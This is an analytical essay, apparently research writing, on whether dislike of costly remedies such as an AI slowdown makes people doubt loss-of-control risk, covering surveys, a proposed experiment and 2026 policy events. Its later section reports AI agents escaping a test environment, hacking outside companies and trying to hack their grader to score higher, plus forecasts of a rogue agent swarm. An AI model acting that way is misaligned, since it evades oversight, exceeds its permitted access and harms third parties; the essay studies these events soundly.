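Bullock and colleagues treat perceived risk as the cause, which is the natural reading because people usually want less of what they fear. But solution aversion would produce the same correlation, because people who hate the idea of a slowdown would score low on both measures. A general dislike of new technology could also raise both. The four questions don't separate misuse from loss of control, so the survey can't show whether the link is stronger for one of them.

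Support for a slowdown averaged 4.79 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, and support for bans averaged 4.71. So the typical respondent somewhat favored the remedies that would cost industry most. For such people, a call to slow down might make a warning more convincing, which would be solution attraction.

Conservatives were no less willing than liberals to slow AI development, and were slightly more in favor of bans. In studying climate change, Campbell and Kay could use party as a rough guide to who would dislike emission limits, but researchers studying AI would have to ask people what they think of a slowdown.

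A much larger study suggests that left and right don't divide over AI in other countries either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person chose between nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, including whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

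People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The other two features each made a difference of only about 3 points. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk to society, but it did not vary with left-right ideology.

The 12 points are not evidence that people would accept a slowdown, because the safety proposals mentioned no drawbacks. A respondent could choose "people's safety against AI harms" without reading that anyone would have to stop training models. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about risk before showing the proposals. That order suits a study of how fear affects policy preferences, but it can't test solution aversion, because the proposals could not have influenced the answers about risk.

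In an exploratory analysis, highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did. This may matter for policymaking because officials tend to come from this group. People in the group may see more to gain from AI, or know more about it, so the difference doesn't have to come from dislike of regulation.

### Germans who found the EU's rules too strict

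If dislike of regulation makes people doubt that AI could get out of control, people who find the existing rules too strict should be the least afraid. A German telephone survey from June 2023 allows a rough check. It asked 1,506 people whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and what they thought of the European Union's planned regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others. Their estimates were:

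| View of the EU's rules | Strongly agree that they fear uncontrollable AI | Strongly or somewhat agree |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 60% | 86% |
| Appropriate | 29% | 62% |
| Too strict | 31% | 59% |
| Don't know | 41% | 69% |

People who wanted stricter rules were far more afraid than everyone else. But those who found the rules too strict were about as afraid as those who found them appropriate, whereas solution aversion predicts that they would be less afraid.

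This is evidence against a large effect, but it isn't strong. Only about 11% of respondents, at most some 170 people, found the rules too strict, so sampling error could hide a true gap of around 10 points. The EU's rules were also much milder than a pause. Only 23% of respondents had heard of them, so most people's opinions of these particular rules can't have shaped a fear they already had.

The high level of fear among people who wanted stricter rules has two possible explanations. They may want stricter rules because they are afraid, or they may have become more afraid because they like regulation. The network contains an arrow from fear to opinion of the rules, but for these two answers on their own, an arrow in the other direction would fit equally well. According to the model, 39.8% of people strongly feared uncontrollable AI, and 47.8% of those people found the rules too weak. Starting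 from the other end, 31.8% found the rules too weak, and 59.8% of those were strongly afraid. Both routes lead to the same number of people:

0.398 × 0.478 = 0.318 × 0.598 = 0.19

19% of people gave both answers, whichever opinion came first. Cremaschi and colleagues also chose part of the variables' order themselves, and they warn that a survey taken at one time can't establish causes.

### Local officials in the United States

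Surveys of the public may be a poor guide to what officials think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

In 2022, 43% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought the government should regulate AI, but the two parties had similar expectations about most of AI's harms and benefits. If Republicans' dislike of regulation had led them to doubt the dangers, they should have expected less harm than Democrats did. In Campbell and Kay's survey on climate change, by contrast, the parties disagreed about both the problem and the remedies.

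This is some of the best evidence that officials can dislike a remedy for AI without dismissing the problem, but it has limits. The main results concern surveillance, misinformation, jobs and other harms quite different from loss of control. Most of these officials also had little reason to defend a position, since 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Republicans' opposition to regulation wasn't firm either. Their support rose from 43% to 68% in a single year, which suggests that many had not made up their minds in 2022.

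Over the same period, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Greater concern may have increased support for regulation, or regulation may have become more acceptable and made it easier to admit concern. ChatGPT could also have caused both increases.

Officials' views on unemployment show more clearly that people can reject a remedy and still believe in the problem. Across the two waves, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their community, but only 24% thought a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would be beneficial. At least half of the officials who expected job losses therefore did not support the payment. However, 76% favored retraining, so officials who disliked the payment had another remedy available.

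None of these officials sits in a national legislature, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A legislator who has spent months negotiating an AI bill would have firmer opinions and more at stake.

### What people argue about when they disagree

People who disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity rarely argue that extinction would be acceptable. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning diverged. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear if a more basic one were resolved.

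Of the basic disagreements that remained, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and only 11% about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually and that good AI systems will help people contain bad ones. Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, replies that a catastrophe of this kind leaves no second chance.

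Language models did most of this sorting, although two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The guests are also mostly experts or well-known commentators, who may argue more carefully than politicians.

Solution aversion may still influence the optimists, even though they have a different theory of how AI works. Someone affected by it would find a forecast that makes the risk look small and probably believe it, rather than say that the risk must be small because a pause would be terrible. Forecasts are well suited to the kind of justification that Kunda describes because nobody can check them yet. Koçak and colleagues analyze only the reasons people give and make no claim about motives.

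Their method could still be useful for studying motives. Researchers could compare what the same person says about the danger when discussing a pause and when discussing safety testing. If the person's forecast became more optimistic whenever a pause came up, that would be suspicious, particularly if there had been no news about AI in between.

### An experiment with two risks and two remedies

A better test would cover both misuse and loss of control, and pair each risk with a costly remedy and a cheap one. Suppose every participant reads about an attack on a power grid that kills several hundred people. In the misuse version, a gang carries out the attack with an AI model's help. In the loss-of-control version, an AI agent attacks the grid against its developer's intentions and nobody can stop it in time. Both versions give the same number of deaths and describe the evidence as equally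 good.

Some participants would then read about a pause, in which every developer must stop training more powerful models for two years. Others would read about a targeted control, which requires developers to prevent their models from attacking power grids but restricts nothing else. The same two descriptions work for both risks. A third of the participants would read about no remedy, making six groups across the two risks. To avoid party cues and suspicion of the scientists' motives, the warning would come from a neutral source and the remedy from someone unconnected to that source.

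Participants would then estimate the chance of such an attack in the next ten years. The researchers would decide in advance what estimate counts as taking the danger seriously. The table shows three results they might get, with invented percentages for the share of people who do so:

| What affects belief | Misuse, targeted control | Misuse, pause | Loss of control, targeted control | Loss of control, pause |
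|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the remedy | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Only the kind of risk | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| A pause, but only for loss of control | 60% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

Public debate mostly pairs misuse with a targeted control and loss of control with a pause, as in the outer two columns. The gap between those columns is 15 points in every row, so only the middle two columns can show which explanation is right.

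In the top row, proposing a pause increases people's doubts about both dangers equally. People in real debates would then doubt the risk of loss of control more simply because its advocates propose pauses more often. In the bottom row, the effect of the remedy depends on the kind of risk, which statisticians call an interaction. Kunda's account gives some reason to expect an interaction if people think the evidence for loss of control is weaker. The interaction may disappear if everyone reads that the evidence for both risks is equally good.

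Detecting an interaction takes a lot of people, because each of the four groups adds its own sampling error. When the share taking the danger seriously is near 50%, where sampling error is largest, the standard error with n people in each group is

√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 1/√n

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. An interaction of 10 points therefore requires

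n = (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

With 784 people in each group, the study would need 3,136 people for the four main groups, or 4,704 with the two groups that read about no remedy. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would require four times as many. The overall effect of the remedy is easier to detect because the researchers can combine the two risks. With groups of 784, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 5 points. For a single risk, they could detect a difference of about 7 points between a pause and no remedy.

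The no-remedy groups would separate solution aversion from solution attraction and also show what remedy people assume when none is mentioned. If many people already associate loss of control with a pause, participants who read about no remedy should believe in that risk almost as little as those who read about a pause.

The experiment could easily miss solution aversion if it used a cross-section of the public. Suppose half of the participants dislike a pause, and reading about one makes them 10 points less likely to take the danger seriously. If the other half like the idea and become 10 points more likely to take the danger seriously, the average change is zero. Several weeks before the experiment, the researchers should therefore ask a larger pool of people what they think of slowing AI down. They could then run the full experiment on people who dislike the idea, and a separate one on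 people who like it. Asking just before the warning would be easier, but it might make everyone think of a pause, including those who are supposed to read about no remedy.

The experiment would also need a larger sample to allow for inattentive respondents. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a demanding test of whether they had read a question. If researchers excluded a similar share here, they would have to recruit about 1,300 people for each group, or nearly 7,800 in total. The test would have to come before the warning, so that the remedy couldn't affect who was excluded.

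Researchers could ask two more questions to help rule out protest answers and ordinary caution. Participants who read about a remedy could rate it before estimating the danger. Afterwards, all participants could say how likely an attack would have to be before they would support a pause.

Running the same experiment on officials would be much harder. Dividing Hatz and colleagues' 504 respondents from 2023 among the four main groups would have put 126 in each, enough to reliably detect only an interaction of about 25 points or an overall effect of the remedy of about 12 points. It would make more sense to drop the interaction and test one risk, loss of control, with two remedies, a pause and a targeted control. With 252 people reading about each remedy, the experiment could still reliably detect only a difference of at least about 12 points, close to the rough guess of 13 points for the climate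 effect.

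## AI incidents and the dispute over slowing down, 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies against their developers' intentions, and the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. These events provide a rough test of the hypothesis's third claim, that officials give loss of control less weight because its remedies cost the industry more. If officials doubted the risk only because the evidence was thin, the break-ins should have reduced their doubts. But if they doubted it because they disliked the idea of a slowdown, they should have remained doubtful, perhaps more vocally as a slowdown became realistic, and been readier to admit the danger when offered a cheap remedy.

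In one respect, 2026 is a better test of solution aversion than 2025, when the officials changed along with the policy. Donald Trump was president throughout 2026, so one can compare what he said and signed when different remedies were being discussed.

### The July attack

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability and reached the open internet. They broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to try to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the agents acted as a swarm, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic has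 also disclosed that its agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls those incidents similar but less severe.

These events are probably still deviations on the scale by Stix and colleagues, because they did little harm and people could end them. But they are much better evidence than the laboratory tests that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed, because the victims were real companies.

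A skeptic could answer that OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task and failed to secure the test environment. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the hacks of 2026 came from uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence, and considers the difference irrelevant to whether Amodei's worries are reasonable. But the difference matters a great deal in choosing a remedy, because negligence calls for better test environments, which are cheap, while a slowdown makes sense mainly if agents will keep misbehaving as they become more capable.

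Amodei takes the second view. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack can make this forecast more believable but can't confirm it.

### Who asked for a slowdown

Anthropic already wanted the option of slowing AI development before the July attack, although the attack seems to have changed what the company was prepared to ask for. In early June it wrote that the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should make the rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei also called for binding regulation in June and warned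 that "serious AI autonomy risks" might arrive soon.

OpenAI's position changed more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its model training. He then suggested developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare for more capable models.

On July 28, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models, including Amodei, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are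 calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this weaker request as a demand to slow down.

OpenAI backed this effort as a company. Its statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* by the blogger thezvi, accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". OpenAI had said much the same before the 2023 pause letter.

Amodei dropped the "at some point" on September 12. In his essay, he wrote that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and proposed three steps:

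- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

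This was milder than the pause the Future of Life Institute had wanted in 2023, because training would continue. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense then because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

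Amodei had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, so if this account is accurate, he changed his mind about the remedy but not about the danger. Someone without solution aversion should behave this way. But he wrote the account three years later, and a person who had rejected the pause for commercial reasons might remember the decision in the same way.

### The replies to Amodei

The table separates what the main participants said in September about the danger from what they said about slowing down. It draws on Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Raj's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (2026), and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

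| Person | The danger | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei | Agreed, and promised to admit evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supported Amodei's call | Supported it |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back new capabilities |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Said that the predictions were not grounded in science | Companies could do it voluntarily |
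| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | Warned that AI companies could be liable for a damaging cyberattack | Supported voluntary slowing and opposed regulation |
| Donald Trump | "A hoax" | Refused to "stop an industry" |

Altman, Hassabis and Musk accepted the danger and some version of the remedy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's version would do little about attacks like the one in July, which began inside a company's own test and didn't depend on a model's release.

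Huang fits solution aversion fairly well. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so he had much to lose from a slowdown, and he rejected the forecast of danger. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on September 14 as investors worried that AI spending would slow, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*. But Huang could have rejected the forecast just as firmly without that stake, as Alan Jacobs, who had no money in AI, did in 2023. Huang also called Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the danger, "courageous", so he was not hostile to everyone who gave such warnings.

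Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In September 2026 he accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, but he also argued that AI companies had a selfish reason to slow down, because they would face lawsuits if their products enabled a very damaging cyberattack. That argument works only if such an attack is possible, so he was no longer arguing that the danger was imaginary, although he may have been thinking of attacks by people misusing the products.

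Sacks also told the companies that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them enough. By his account, he objected to a government requiring a slowdown but would accept an expensive one that companies chose. Campbell and Kay's climate experiment left open whether people object to government coercion or to cost, because emission limits involve both. Sacks's support for a voluntary slowdown is weak evidence of his position, however, if he doubted that any company would choose one.

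### The president's "hoax"

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that it was all "a hoax" and that robots were not going to take over the world. On social media, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

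Trump came closer than any other senior official since 2023 to displaying solution aversion in public. He denied the danger once a slowdown had become a realistic possibility, and he cited the cost of the remedy as a reason to reject the warning. In 2025, members of his administration had mostly criticized remedies and said nothing about loss of control.

The argument is poor. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Executives lose money in a slowdown, so perhaps they would call for one 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the listener's estimate should rise to 40%. If Sacks is right that regulation would benefit these companies, they might call for it 20% of the time even without any danger. The ratio is then 1.5, and the estimate should rise only to 14%. The listener should become less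 worried only if executives are more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true.

Trump had other reasons to refuse to slow down. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone can refuse on these grounds and still consider the danger large, as the official who fears Chinese developers did. Trump denied the danger anyway, perhaps because this made his refusal easier to defend with technology shares falling and midterm elections less than two months away.

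Trump may also have been reacting to the people involved. He attacked Amodei by name, and told Huang that talk of danger was helping "political people" and China. This resembles the zero-sum thinking that Kafka and colleagues connected with solution aversion, in which admitting a problem means letting the other side win. Such thinking would explain the denial even if Trump didn't care what a slowdown would cost.

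He did not deny the danger entirely. In the same call he said that "we have to be a little bit careful" and had to do things "prudently", but that this didn't mean stopping an industry. He therefore accepted some danger but rejected an expensive remedy for it. "Robots taking over the world" is also the most extreme form of loss of control, and someone could dismiss it and still worry about agents that hack into companies.

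### A ban in June and an accord in September

The Trump administration had already shown that it would hold back an AI model when it feared misuse. In June it banned Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, Garekar reports. It had to use export control law, since the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. By August the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

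The ban does not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis well, because it was expensive for Anthropic and officials imposed it without concluding that the misuse of AI was a hoax. But it covered only one company's products and lasted two weeks. Trump also signed an executive order that month that let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review.

On September 29, the president and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models internally, have a team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody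 can enforce it in court.

The accord's list of dangers is more surprising than its remedies. It includes the three on the Commerce Department's June 2025 list (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), but the signatories also promised to monitor their models' alignment and to prevent AI systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes. Such unintended hacking is a mild form of loss of control, and Trump signed the accord 15 days after calling the fears a hoax.

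As solution aversion predicts, the administration treated the danger as a hoax when the remedy was a slowdown and as worth an agreement when the remedy was self-policing. But the remedy also placed little burden on industry in June 2025, when the Commerce Department wanted voluntary agreements with developers and still left loss of control off its list. Something other than the burden must explain why the risk was on the list in 2026. The July attack is the obvious explanation, which suggests that evidence influenced what the administration was willing to acknowledge. But political pressure from the attack could have had the same effect without changing anyone's beliefs.

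Signing the accord is not good evidence that an executive believed in the danger. Huang, who had dismissed the forecasts, signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had indicated agreement with Amodei and was present but did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta and called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, a remark that commits him to very little on either the danger or the pace of development.

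Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-September. Garekar reports that lawmakers were discussing proposals ranging from protection against biological and nuclear threats to a ban on superintelligence. In late November, thezvi noted in *AI #196* that senators were calling for action and that the country now had a national policy for screening orders of nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). A targeted control on misuse had thus advanced again, while Congress had no comparable measure for slowing frontier development. The low cost of screening to AI companies is enough to explain this difference, without assuming that lawmakers doubted the risk of losing control of AI.

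### What China changes

How officials act when cooperation with China looks possible is one sign of whether China is their main reason for refusing to slow down. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed this step and its encouragement of further cooperation. The agreement implies that both governments think AI incidents can happen, but these could include cyberattacks by criminals as well as models escaping control. The hotline also doesn't limit development in either country. It shows that both governments will take a joint precaution that requires little of them, but not whether American officials would acknowledge more danger if China offered to slow down too.

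The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described the proposal in Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted any slowdown to keep the American lead, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese readers who distrust Amodei could discount his warning for that reason, as Trump did, even though the two governments suspect him of opposite things.

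A slowdown by the United States alone may shrink its lead over China less than officials assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They do this by learning from American models and research, hiring people who bring ideas with them, and sometimes stealing ideas. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

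That argument is strongest for delays in release. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. The estimate can still be used to test the China explanation. Officials who refuse only because they expect China to overtake the United States should want to know whether the estimate is right. If they show no interest, or turn to another objection, fear of China was probably not their main reason.

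### Why a company would ask to be slowed down

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

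Solution aversion predicts that the companies with the most to lose from a remedy will doubt the danger most. Yet in 2026, two of the companies that would bear much of the cost of a slowdown were asking for one. They may be sincerely worried, want their rivals to be bound too, or expect to make money from a slowdown, and they could easily have more than one of these motives.

The wish to bind rivals makes sense in the earlier example of two companies, where a joint pause is worth 5 to each and a race is worth 4, but a company that pauses alone gets nothing and its rival gets 8. Suppose a law imposes a penalty of more than 4 on any company that continues. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does, because continuing brings less than 4 instead of 5 if the rival pauses, and less than 0 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both companies end up with 5 instead of 4. A worried executive would want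 such a law, and with these payoffs so would a purely selfish one. Sacks and Huang both answered that "you can slow down voluntarily", but this doesn't address much of the companies' difficulty, because a company that pauses alone loses out to its rival.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. The proposed wait is roughly four to six times as long. One can call this hypocrisy, but a sincere company would also ask for a longer wait than it adopted alone if waiting hurt it only when its competitors did not wait.

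The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic's rivals made no matching promise. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. UA.News reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. But smaller-scale research continued and should recover some of the lost time.

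Anthropic had also been speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks did before. The delay may be a sacrifice in a race with OpenAI and still leave frontier development moving much faster than in 2025.

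Tech Trenches makes the case that the announcement had a commercial motive. Anthropic had held its initial public offering, the largest on record, on November 19, 11 days before the announcement. In its October 26 prospectus, it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, so part of the news was old. No outsider had seen the original training schedule, and the company kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

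The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence that investors saw the delay as responsible and rewarded it. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote.

Regulatory capture is a more serious possibility. Licenses, audits and tests cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Limits on the pace of capabilities, however, would restrain the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, unless the rules stopped them too. Sacks's accusation is therefore more plausible for some of Amodei's other proposals than for the one that provoked it.

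His other accusation, about liability, does not fit Amodei's proposals well. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government. An executive who wanted regulation mainly to protect his company from liability would have asked for the opposite on both points.

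Solution aversion may also affect the people who call for pacing. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. The first two reasons concern the drawbacks of a pause. The third is a belief about the danger, and it allows Anthropic to keep operating. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he holds this belief, and would like him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, even China. If he would still refuse, the China argument was never decisive.

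Outsiders can't yet check much of this. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested using it to track the speed of progress. The embedded evaluators should be able to confirm whether a company is keeping its promises, but thezvi finds that they have not received the same full access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. An extension would be hard to explain as marketing, particularly if a competitor had just released a better model.
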